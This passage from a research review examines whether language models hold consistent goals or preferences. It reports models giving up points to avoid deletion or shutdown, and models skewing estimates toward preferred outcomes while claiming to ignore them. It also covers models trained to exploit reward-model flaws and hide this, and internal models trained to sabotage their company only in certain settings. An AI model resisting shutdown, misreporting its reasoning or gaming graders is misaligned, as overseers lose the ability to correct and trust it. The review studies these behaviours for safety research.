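The middle result is also fragile. Its p-value of 0.02 narrowly misses the usual threshold after correction for testing three protocols. An ordinary correlation, using the scores instead of their ranks, was 0.42 and not distinguishable from zero. Dropping neutral answers can also distort a ranking. Each value is compared with 15 others, so if a model is neutral 80% of the time, only about three comparisons count. A value that wins its only non-neutral comparison will then rank above one that wins nine out of ten.

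Neutral answers don't show that a model lacks a unified goal. Even a model that always trades privacy against truthfulness at the same rate needs to know how much of each is at stake. An abstract question doesn't include that information, so "it depends" would be the right answer. A model with context-dependent values could give the same answer, and so could one that has learned to be diplomatic.

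Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own abstract ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely improved agreement and often reduced it. The instructions told models always to favour the higher-ranked value, however little of it was at stake, whereas with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a big gain in completion can outweigh a small loss of candour. The instructions could therefore have pulled a model away from its usual choices even if its stated ranking described them accurately.

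*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models 23 general questions of principle and then posed concrete versions, changing one detail at a time. The probability that a model followed the principle it had originally favoured changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Not all of these changes are contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the concrete version, the model plays Peter and says which of two women he likes. A model could consistently believe that most people care more about looks and that Peter doesn't. In another example, the model first decides whether a car should swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, and then whether it should swerve into two. Changing the answer could be reasonable because the car would hit one more person.

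### Same payoffs, different story

Economists have tried to avoid this problem by changing the story while keeping the payoffs the same. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper in a Federal Reserve series, starts from the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, A keeps the rest, and if B refuses, A keeps everything, so A earns the most by offering nothing.

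In one retelling, a traveller back from Japan offers to sell an acquaintance leftover yen at a discount. If the acquaintance declines, the traveller exchanges the yen for its full value. The discount plays the same role as the share of the pot. The table shows the estimated offers when the researchers didn't ask for a reason.

| Model | Advising Player A | Selling yen to an acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
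| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% |

In another version, a currency trader offered an institutional buyer a discount. OLMo 2's estimated offer then fell to 11% or less, depending on the sum involved, and Phi 4's fell to 42% or less.

Cook and colleagues interpret the even splits as aversion to inequality, which weakens when the story hides the social side of the problem. But the prompt for advising Player A gives A's objective as getting as many points as possible. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 still recommended giving away half, which looks more like a failure to follow the problem than a taste for fairness. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% as an adviser and 44% when it played Player A itself, but this difference could be due to the player's prompt not mentioning maximising points.

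The models' reasons also suggest that some of them were answering for the wrong game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. Gemma 3 offered nothing or close to it, reasoning that the other player would take something over nothing. Both arguments belong to the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the dictator game, a refusal costs Player A nothing. The researchers also included a game in which B chooses between the two shares, and models sensibly split the pot about evenly. But an even split is also the fairest answer in that game, so a model that always answers "half" would pass too.

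A person with a fixed concern for fairness might well share a windfall with a stranger and still charge a bank the full price, so offers could reasonably change with the story. If that were the reason, one would expect a bigger discount for a best friend than for an acquaintance. The researchers tried both, and the offers differed by about two percentage points or less, with no consistent direction.

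They found that the story affected patience in a similar way. In one problem, an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit must decide whether to accept a job at a certain wage or wait for a better one. The researchers also presented this problem as the sale of a financial asset. From the models' decisions, they estimated a discount factor, the value of a payment next period relative to the same payment now. Mistral Small 3.1 had a discount factor of about 0.18 when selling the asset and 0.64 when looking for work. Phi 4 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.58 when selling the asset and 0.20 when looking for work. Neither model seems to apply a single level of patience everywhere, but nearly all the models sometimes accepted less than they were already receiving, which is a mistake at any level of patience.

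The form of a question can matter even when the story doesn't change. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of someone's priorities, such as keeping air fares low. The models then estimated what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model says the person would pay $400 for flight X, which costs $360, and $300 for flight Y, which costs $220. The person gains $40 from X and $80 from Y. If another question asks how much Y's price would have to rise to make the two equally attractive, the answer should be $40:

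(value of Y − price of Y) − (value of X − price of X) = 80 − 40

The researchers averaged 15 answers to each question and compared the two methods on 48 pairs of offers. The share of pairs in which the amounts differed significantly ranged from 41.7% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 87.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the question led a model to clearly favour the opposite offer much less often, in 2.1% to 12.5% of pairs.

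Even the best-fitting set of values differed from the models' average answers by 1.6–6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9–44.9% for hotels. Qwen had the largest error on hotels. Yet it had the fewest detected disagreements overall, probably because noisier answers make disagreements harder to confirm.

These preferences belonged to the person in the description, who stayed the same throughout, so a shift in the model's own goals is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The mismatch instead shows how much disagreement the form of a question can cause. Researchers who find that a model's exchange rates change between settings need a baseline like this before they attribute the change to its values.

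### Giving up points to avoid deletion

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) kept the format the same and changed the stakes. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with instructions to maximise their points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: less GPU power, restricted capabilities, a shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the size of each penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at every level.

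This gave 48 combinations of model and category. In 23 of them, the level had a statistically significant effect on how often the model chose 3. The researchers judged only the five in the top two rows of the table to be meaningfully coherent. The top three rows all require a significant effect.

| Classification | Effect size d | Shape of the curve | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Above 0.8 | Smooth, never changes direction | 1 |
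| Threshold | Above 0.5 | Smooth or with a sharp jump, never changes direction | 4 |
| Weak | Above 0.2 | Any | 17 |
| No trade-off | Everything else | Any | 26 |

The effect size d is the difference between a model's average behaviour at levels 0–5 and at levels 6–10, divided by the spread within those two ranges.

The requirement about direction is very strict. GPT-4o's choices changed by 90 percentage points as the capability restriction grew, with a d of 3.43, but they count as "weak" because the curve didn't move in the same direction throughout. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing 3 fell evenly from 95% to 5%. With 50 answers per level, random variation alone would make the measured curve rise at some point more than two thirds of the time.

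The effect size also has a problem, because it depends on where a model switches. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped choosing 3 as soon as there was any chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped when the level reached 5. Both switched cleanly and never went back, but d is 0.58 for Opus and 2.89 for Sonnet. If Opus had scored slightly lower, its perfectly orderly choices would have been classified as weak. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

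They also interpret "no trade-off" as a sign that a model has no detectable preference structure. But a model that chooses 3 at every level is following the prompt's instructions. Its flat curve gets the lowest classification here, though it would have received a perfect score on the ladders of Ajayi and colleagues.

Even the one adaptive result, from Gemini 2.5 Pro on restricted capabilities, is hard to interpret because the prompt describes the top of the scale as "the longest shutdown imaginable". Gemini may have been responding to the restriction, the shutdown or both.

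Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid any risk of deletion, but the length of a shutdown didn't affect its choices. The researchers suggest that Claude models have separate triggers for particular threats and no unified system of preferences. However, a fixed set of preference weights could produce the same behaviour, since deletion is permanent and a shutdown may not be.

Models might also avoid these penalties only because a deleted or restricted player can't earn points later. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and GPT-4o began avoiding oversight at a lower level than before, neither of which fits that explanation. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers count as partial support for it. But the estimated effect shrank by only a fifth. The researchers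 also collected 10 answers per level instead of 50, and the smaller sample is enough to explain most of the loss of significance.

### Separating changed values from a changed question

When a model chooses differently in a new setting, its values may depend on context, it may have misread one of the questions, or it may be responding sensibly to a relevant difference. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the facts and the format separately, and by checking whether the model understood each version.

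For the dictator game, researchers could first ask the model in a separate conversation how much Player A receives if B refuses. A model that answers "nothing" has confused the game with the ultimatum game, and its offers shouldn't count as evidence about fairness. Researchers could then write four versions with identical payoffs, in which the model either divides a pot or sells currency, and the other party is either a friend who needs the money or a bank. The table gives invented offers from two models that pass the comprehension test.

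| Model | Pot, friend | Pot, bank | Currency, friend | Currency, bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to who benefits | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Weights depend on the format | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |

The first model's choices change for a reason that applies in both formats, so one set of priorities can explain them. The second changes its offer even though the people and payoffs are the same. Researchers would have to decide in advance which facts count as relevant. Otherwise they could explain away any shift by redescribing the options, which is the weakness of Broome's defence of transitivity.

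The model could still produce the second pattern by guessing what the user wants, since people who ask about currency trades usually want to make money. Stating the user's wishes in all four versions would reduce this problem. Asking a factual question in each format, such as which of two sums is larger, would show whether the format disturbs the model's judgment in general.

Cook and colleagues tested roughly half of this design when they compared a best friend with an acquaintance in the yen sale. The relationship made almost no difference, while the format made a large difference for several models. This result is closer to the second row than the first, but without a comprehension test, the models that confused the two games could produce the same result.

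## Do preferred outcomes change how a model works?

If a model's ranking of outcomes reflects a goal, the ranking should affect both what the model picks and how well it does the work. Someone who loves giant pandas will probably write a better funding application for a panda reserve than for a cockroach sanctuary. Even the tests that made models perform their chosen task showed only which task they would take, not how hard they would work at it.

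The prediction also assumes that effort has some cost. Suppose a model chooses its effort e to maximise

p(e)·V − c(e)

where p(e) is the chance of success, V is how much the model values what success brings about, and c(e) is the cost of the effort. With invented numbers, say that careful writing raises the chance of winning a contest from 50% to 70% and costs 0.3. If a win saves 60 pandas, worth 2, the extra care gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it is worth taking. If a win saves one cockroach, worth 0.5, the extra care gains only 0.1. If effort cost nothing, the model would do its best in both cases and the entries would be equally good.

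### A writing contest with a prize

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested this prediction on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first used the same kind of utility model as Mazeika and colleagues to fit each model's rankings in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and political policies. On pairs left out of the fitting, the utility model predicted 94.4% of choices on average and never less than 88.9%.

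The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote two entries for the same task, such as an essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes. The two prompts differed only in the promised outcome. One outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. In GPT-5.4 mini's animal ranking, for example, saving 60 giant pandas is near the top and saving one cockroach is near the bottom.

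Without seeing the promised outcomes, three other models judged which entry in each pair was better. They read each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. Of 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner and the rest were ties. Leaving out the ties, the entry written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Average win rates for the four tasks ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts.

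None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for the high-ranked outcome. However, these tests could have missed smaller advantages, because each combination had only about 138 pairs with a winner. After correction for 28 tests, the high-ranked outcome would have had to win about 64% of those pairs to count as a positive result. The overall average is more informative, since it makes an advantage of more than a few percentage points unlikely.

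### Could the models have written better?

The result would mean little if the models always wrote equally well, or if the judges couldn't tell good entries from mediocre ones. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran positive controls, comparisons that should show a difference if the method works. In the main control, a win would fund healthcare at a children's hospital under both prompts, but one prompt also included an instruction to use "the maximum care and effort available to you". This instruction produced clearly better work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

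| What differed between the prompts | Entry judged | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for effort or no request | With request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or none stated | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A request for effort also made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. The judges tended to favour longer entries, so part of the improvement may just be due to length. The control still shows that the models could vary their writing and that the judges would notice, which is all it needs to show.

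The harmful outcomes included funding research into bioweapons that target ethnic groups. Models sometimes refused to take part, and the researchers removed those replies. The remaining entries were still worse than entries written with no stated outcome, so an outcome described in the contest prompt can affect the quality of a model's work.

This makes it harder to conclude that preferences don't motivate the models at all. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and didn't place those outcomes on the fitted rankings. But the models would presumably rank them very low, and doing worse work is one way to act on a preference against an outcome.

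The ranked outcomes show a hint of the same effect. In the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the entry for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about the experiment, attributes this result entirely to policies. Compared with when the prompt stated no outcome, models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked low but no better for policies they ranked high. Researchers could investigate why by ranking harmful, mildly unwelcome and welcome outcomes together. If quality fell steadily with rank, the ranking itself would seem to matter, whereas a sudden drop at bioweapons would look more like a trained reaction to dangerous requests.

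### Donations, refusals and right answers

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models, which they did not name. They measured each model's preferences by showing it pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients and asking which had the more positive impact on the world. They then used separate conversations to test whether these preferences predicted the model's advice, refusals and accuracy.

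To test advice, a user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two recipients to give it to. The models often refused to choose, so in one version the researchers repeated each question up to 100 times and counted the attempts needed to get a choice. To measure accuracy, they used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The user promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named recipient if the model's answer was right. The table shows rank correlations with the models' preferences. A positive figure for refusals means a model refused more often when it liked the recipients less.

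| Model | Donation advice | Refusals to advise | Accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

The donation results are the strongest, but they provide the least evidence about motivation. Asking which charity does more good is almost the same as asking which deserves a donation, so a model could answer both questions from general knowledge without any motivation to help either charity. The refusals are more interesting because nobody asked the models to treat recipients differently. But a controversial organisation might get both a low rating and more refusals because training made the model cautious about controversy.

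On BoolQ, only models B and C had clearly positive correlations, and the effects were tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more right answers out of 9,427. The correlation can still be as high as 0.64 because it measures how well the ranking of recipients by preference matches their ranking by accuracy, and with so many questions, even small differences in accuracy can be ranked fairly reliably. Model D tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and its negative correlation was statistically significant on a second set of questions.

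Slama and colleagues also tried longer tasks that require tools, using 53 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Each model worked on behalf of its five favourite and five least favourite recipients, with five attempts at every task for each recipient. No model's performance differed significantly between the two groups. But each model made only 1,325 attempts per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If about half the attempts succeeded, chance could produce gaps of roughly 4 and 7 percentage points, so an effect as small as the one on BoolQ would have gone undetected.

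### Naming a favourite and working for it

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether each answer was the option with the highest utility in that model's fitted ranking. The share of such answers rose with MMLU accuracy and exceeded 60% in the largest models. The researchers take this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

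The test removes the letters A and B and the restriction to two options, so it shows that the ranking isn't only a product of the forced-choice format. But naming a painting takes no more effort than picking it from a pair. A model that has learned which painting critics admire most could name it both times, and a larger model would be more likely to have learned this. Less random error would also bring the two answers closer together. A model works for an outcome only if its preference affects something else, such as the quality of an essay about parking, when the prompt doesn't ask about the preference.

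Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that a model's preferences can influence its answers even when the user doesn't want them to. In one test, a user couldn't decide between two leisure activities and asked the model to pick one at random. GPT-5.5's picks still had a correlation of 0.81 with its stated preferences. The correlation fell to 0.07, indistinguishable from zero, when the model had a coin-flipping tool.

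A second test is closer to work. The researchers asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. The measure of bias was

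bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning about 90% of their estimates triggered the good donation. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, meaning 58% of its estimates did. Claude models often revised their assumptions until the estimate would trigger the good donation, while writing that they were ignoring the bet. Models also tended to reason longer when their first estimate would not trigger the good donation.

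So a promised outcome can change how a model works. The result may differ from the writing contest because the model knew exactly which answers would bring about the good donation and only had to adjust an assumption about giraffes, whereas changing one number can't make an essay win. The stronger models in the giraffe test may also behave differently, since Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of cost.

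It is less clear that the bias comes from the models' own values. The bias was as large or nearly as large when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked. In another version, the estimate decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, and Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. Some of the bias may therefore come from the models guessing what the user would like.

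Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment on effort itself, in which models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is the most direct evidence against the null result. But the task was to send the money, so a model could also have given up sooner because it was wary of helping a particular recipient, much as models refused to advise on some donations.

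### What could explain the null result?

The models may already have been performing as well as they could. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Effort* that this is always the case, because a query triggers a fixed computation whatever reward the prompt offers. They gave 23 models eight kinds of task, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt offered $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there would be no payment. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* that tips and threats had no meaningful overall effect on performance on difficult benchmarks.

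The claim about fixed computation is too strong, since a model that reasons before answering can write more or less reasoning. The request for effort rules out a ceiling in the writing contest. Entries for high-ranked outcomes also won only 48.6% of the time against entries written for the children's hospital without that request, so they still had room to improve. A ceiling remains plausible for exams and puzzles. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that even a very strong appeal for effort didn't raise scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming. It is therefore weak evidence about motivation if a promised reward makes no difference on such tests.

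Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, did find signs of variable effort in five older models. Telling the models that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard led to shorter and worse answers, but that prompt comes close to an instruction not to try. Promising $1,000 had mixed effects. The models' ratings of their own motivation also correlated with the judged quality of their work, at 0.33 to 0.41. But those correlations are across different tasks, and a model may report little motivation to count to a billion because it expects to do it badly. The writing contest avoids this problem by keeping the task the same.

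The promised outcomes may not have mattered enough to affect the models' work, but two results make this explanation less likely. If it were correct, larger gaps in utility should have produced larger advantages, but the estimated increase was only 0.7 percentage points per unit of utility, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.2, and the average gap was about two units. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't lead to better results than a prompt with nothing at stake. The explanation remains possible because a model could rank 60 pandas above a cockroach every time without either mattering enough to improve its essays.

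The models may also have failed to connect the prize with the quality of their work, although letting them reason first made no difference on the essays. Or they may not have believed in the sponsor. The post argues against disbelief because harmful outcomes affected quality in the same kind of prompt, and because the models' written reasoning showed belief much more often than suspicion. The first argument is only partly convincing, since a model trained to avoid bioweapons might react to the word itself without believing that any money would be paid. The written reasoning is better evidence, though models don't always write down what influences them, as the giraffe estimates show.

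None of the controls rules out that training makes models work equally hard for every user. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences when a task is framed as helping someone. Researchers could test this by repeating the contest on versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training. If preferred outcomes had more effect in versions with less of this training, that would mean the preferences were there all along and the training had suppressed their effect.

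That habit could itself come from a unified goal. A model whose overriding priority was to do what the user asks would write equally well for pandas and cockroaches, and better when the user asked for more effort. The null result therefore doesn't show that these models lack a unified goal. It is evidence that their ranking of pandas, policies and lives saved isn't that goal, because the ranking had little or no effect on how well they wrote.

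## Do the tests work on systems whose goals are known?

A positive result on a test for unified goals means little until researchers know how often capable models without such goals also test positive. Suppose a test detects a unified goal in 90% of the models that have one, but also in 60% of capable models that don't. If a researcher initially considers the two cases equally likely, a positive result raises the probability of a unified goal only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. With a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 60%, the same result would raise it to about 95%. To measure the false-alarm rate, researchers need systems whose goals they already know.

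### Goals in small simulated worlds

In a small enough world, researchers can calculate the best behaviour for any goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, used such worlds to score policies. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Their score compares two ways in which a policy could have arisen:

G = P(policy | best for random rewards) / P(policy | random actions)

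In a simple example with two rooms, an agent can stay where it is or move to the other room. It has four policies, so choosing an action at random for each room produces each policy 25% of the time. If the rooms carry random rewards, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. "Settle in room 1" and "settle in room 2" are each best half the time, so both score 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. "Always stay" and "always move" are never best, barring ties, so they score 0.

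Larger worlds have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from rewards, then G = p / (1 − p). They also tried sparse rewards, where only a few states or moves are rewarded, because an agent has to plan further ahead to reach them.

One study generated 10,000 worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue to where a policy came from was how often it stayed in the same state. Optimal policies did this less often than random ones. But the study's classifiers weren't good enough to tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards spread over the whole world.

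A check in a simulated taxi game went worse. The researchers took policies trained to deliver passengers and changed 70 to 80 of their 500 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the scores, but the scores barely changed. The classifier seems to have measured how often the taxi stayed in one place. Xu and Rivera call the taxi tests inconclusive and warn that such a classifier could instead measure how much training a policy has had.

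MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better a goal predicts its behaviour than random choice does. Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and heads towards it with probability q. Its score is

ln 2 + q·ln q + (1 − q)·ln(1 − q)

The score is 0 for a mouse that moves at random, 0.19 for one that moves toward the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 for one that always does. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

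The researchers tested the measure on an agent crossing a grid beside a cliff, with rewards they had set. As they replaced more of its best moves with random ones, the score fell towards zero, even though the agent's goal stayed the same. A low score can therefore mean either that an agent has no goal or that it pursues one badly. Everitt and colleagues later tried to avoid this problem by measuring ability separately.

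In another experiment, the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing that goal. When the algorithm had to infer the goal, the score stayed high, but the inferred goal covered only the nearest target squares. So a utility function can predict behaviour very well without being the goal that produced it, and the same could be true of one fitted to a preference survey.

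MacDermott and colleagues also caution against applying the measure to a language model's text, because a flexible enough set of utility functions will fit any consistent pattern of output.

Looking inside a network doesn't necessarily reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the result seems narrower. Many different sets of weights can perform the same task, and running each network on a few examples would probably have shown which task it had learned.

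### A network that learned two goals

In those experiments, the researchers chose the goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied goals that a network had learned in training. The network was trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

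Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split. Always guessing that the network would go for the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4% of the time. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues, much as shard theory predicts.

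A network whose only goal was cheese could show a similar pattern if it often failed to detect the cheese from a distance and headed for the corner by default. The researchers' work on the network's internals makes this less likely. They found eleven channels, or sets of internal signals, that track the cheese. Raising a single value in one channel often sent the network to the matching place in the maze, as if the cheese were there. But it still didn't go to some of these places, especially those far from the route to the corner, so a strong signal wasn't always enough. However, the edit may have been a weaker signal than real cheese, which drew the network more reliably.

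A consistency test would probably miss the second goal if the cheese was always close to the fork, or always in the top-right corner, where both goals lead to the same place.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* builds on the work with small worlds. The researchers told GPT-OSS-20B to reach a square in a grid and showed it the whole grid as text. They also trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid, including the walls, the goal and its own position, from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Those moves look more like mistakes about the grid than a failure to pursue the goal. The reconstruction was rough, though, and across all moves, the model's choices fitted the real grid about 87% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed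 one.

The researchers also put a useless key in some grids. When there was no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. So even when researchers state a model's goal themselves, they may not know everything that influences its choices.

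### Preferences trained into language models

The closest thing to a known-answer test of a preference survey comes from economics. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between investments, which they valued as

V = μ − β·(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the aversion to risk. Suppose one investment returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30. An investor with a β of 0.0001 values them at 7.98 and 9.90 and takes the riskier one. With a β of 0.0045, the values are 7.26 and 5.50, and the investor takes the safer one.

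Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one towards each of these values of β, then estimated β from choices that weren't in the training data.

| Trained β | Estimated β | Standard error | Transitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 1.00 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.96 |

Each target is more than three reported standard errors from its estimate, so neither lies within the 95% confidence interval, although the researchers write that both do. The estimates are still close, with errors of 13% and 1.3%, and the method easily tells the two copies apart. The second copy fell slightly short of perfect transitivity, although its training used a single formula.

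Training also made one copy's choices about 26 times as sensitive to differences in value, and the other's about 18 times. Training a model to answer a certain way can make it much more consistent on a subject without a general gain in ability or a goal of its own. Buchanan and Foster measured one-letter answers about investments, so their result doesn't show whether the trained attitude to risk would govern anything else.

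Mazeika and colleagues trained the same base model on a much wider range of preferences. They had a language model simulate a citizen assembly, with members' profiles drawn from US census data, and collected the members' choices. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test questions.

The researchers also repeated their check on open-ended questions. Answers named the model's own highest-scoring option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. They reasonably describe this as mostly preserved, but if the training had replaced one set of working priorities with another, the open-ended answers should have followed the new ranking about as well as they followed the old one. The drop may only be noise, or it could mean that some of the new preferences apply only in the multiple-choice format where the model learned them.

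### Finding an objective that someone has hidden

Auditing games test whether people can find a model's goal without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study led by Samuel Marks, one group trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. Preference surveys, like the team that failed, don't use training data.

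Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether its behaviour had a common source. They first trained it on invented documents about some 50 flaws, such as a grader that favours answers with film recommendations, and then trained it to exploit all but five of them. A version trained on pairs of better and worse answers came to exploit those five more as well, which it should not have done if it had learned only a list of habits. Another version, which had only imitated high-scoring answers, generalised less well, so similar training can apparently produce either a general objective or something closer to a list of habits.

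*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released a larger set of known cases. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text.

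The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models that had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the tool helped much less, and the benefit largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing. A test that looks reliable on goals planted one way can therefore fail on goals planted another way. These success rates measure only how often an investigator finds a behaviour that is there. Measuring false alarms requires giving the same investigator models with nothing planted in them.

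Planting a behaviour in a model may not work as intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the benchmark. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the untrained Qwen3 14B did. Only seven passed, so a test that finds nothing in one of the other six may be correct.

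### The comparison nobody has made

These studies lack a pair of equally able models, one with a single order of priorities and one whose order depends on the setting. Anthropic has built something like the second. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, and they generally did so only when people inside the company were using them. To test for unified goals, researchers would also need a matching model that behaves the same way in every setting.

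Researchers could start with one model and train several copies on choices between candour and finishing the job. A single-order copy would learn to weight candour at 0.7 and completion at 0.3 in surveys, essays and programming tasks. A setting-dependent copy would learn the same weights in surveys and the reverse in programming tasks. Both would see the same prompts equally often, and only the rewarded choices would differ. A third copy would answer factual questions about those prompts, such as which report mentions more failed tests. If its preferences became as orderly as the others', practice with the format would be enough to explain the improvement.

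The researchers would then confirm that the copies did equally well on factual questions in every setting. They would also need to test the copies in a setting they had left out of training, such as customer emails. If the single-order copy didn't favour candour there too, it might have learned three separate habits that happened to agree, so it wouldn't be a known case of a unified goal. The five held-back flaws in the auditing replication served the same purpose.

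Repeating all this with a smaller model from the same family would separate the effects of ability from those of goals. A good test for a unified goal should distinguish single-order from setting-dependent copies at both sizes and give similar results for large and small copies that had the same training.

| Test | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting cycles in one survey | Fewer cycles in single-order copies | Equal numbers in both kinds of copy, but fewer in larger ones |
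| Comparing rankings across settings | Rankings match in single-order copies and reverse in the others | Rankings shift about as much in both |
| Ladders of similar options | Few dips in any copy whose priorities are fixed in that setting | Many dips even in single-order copies |
| Goal-directedness adjusted for ability | Large and small copies with the same training score alike | Larger copies score higher |
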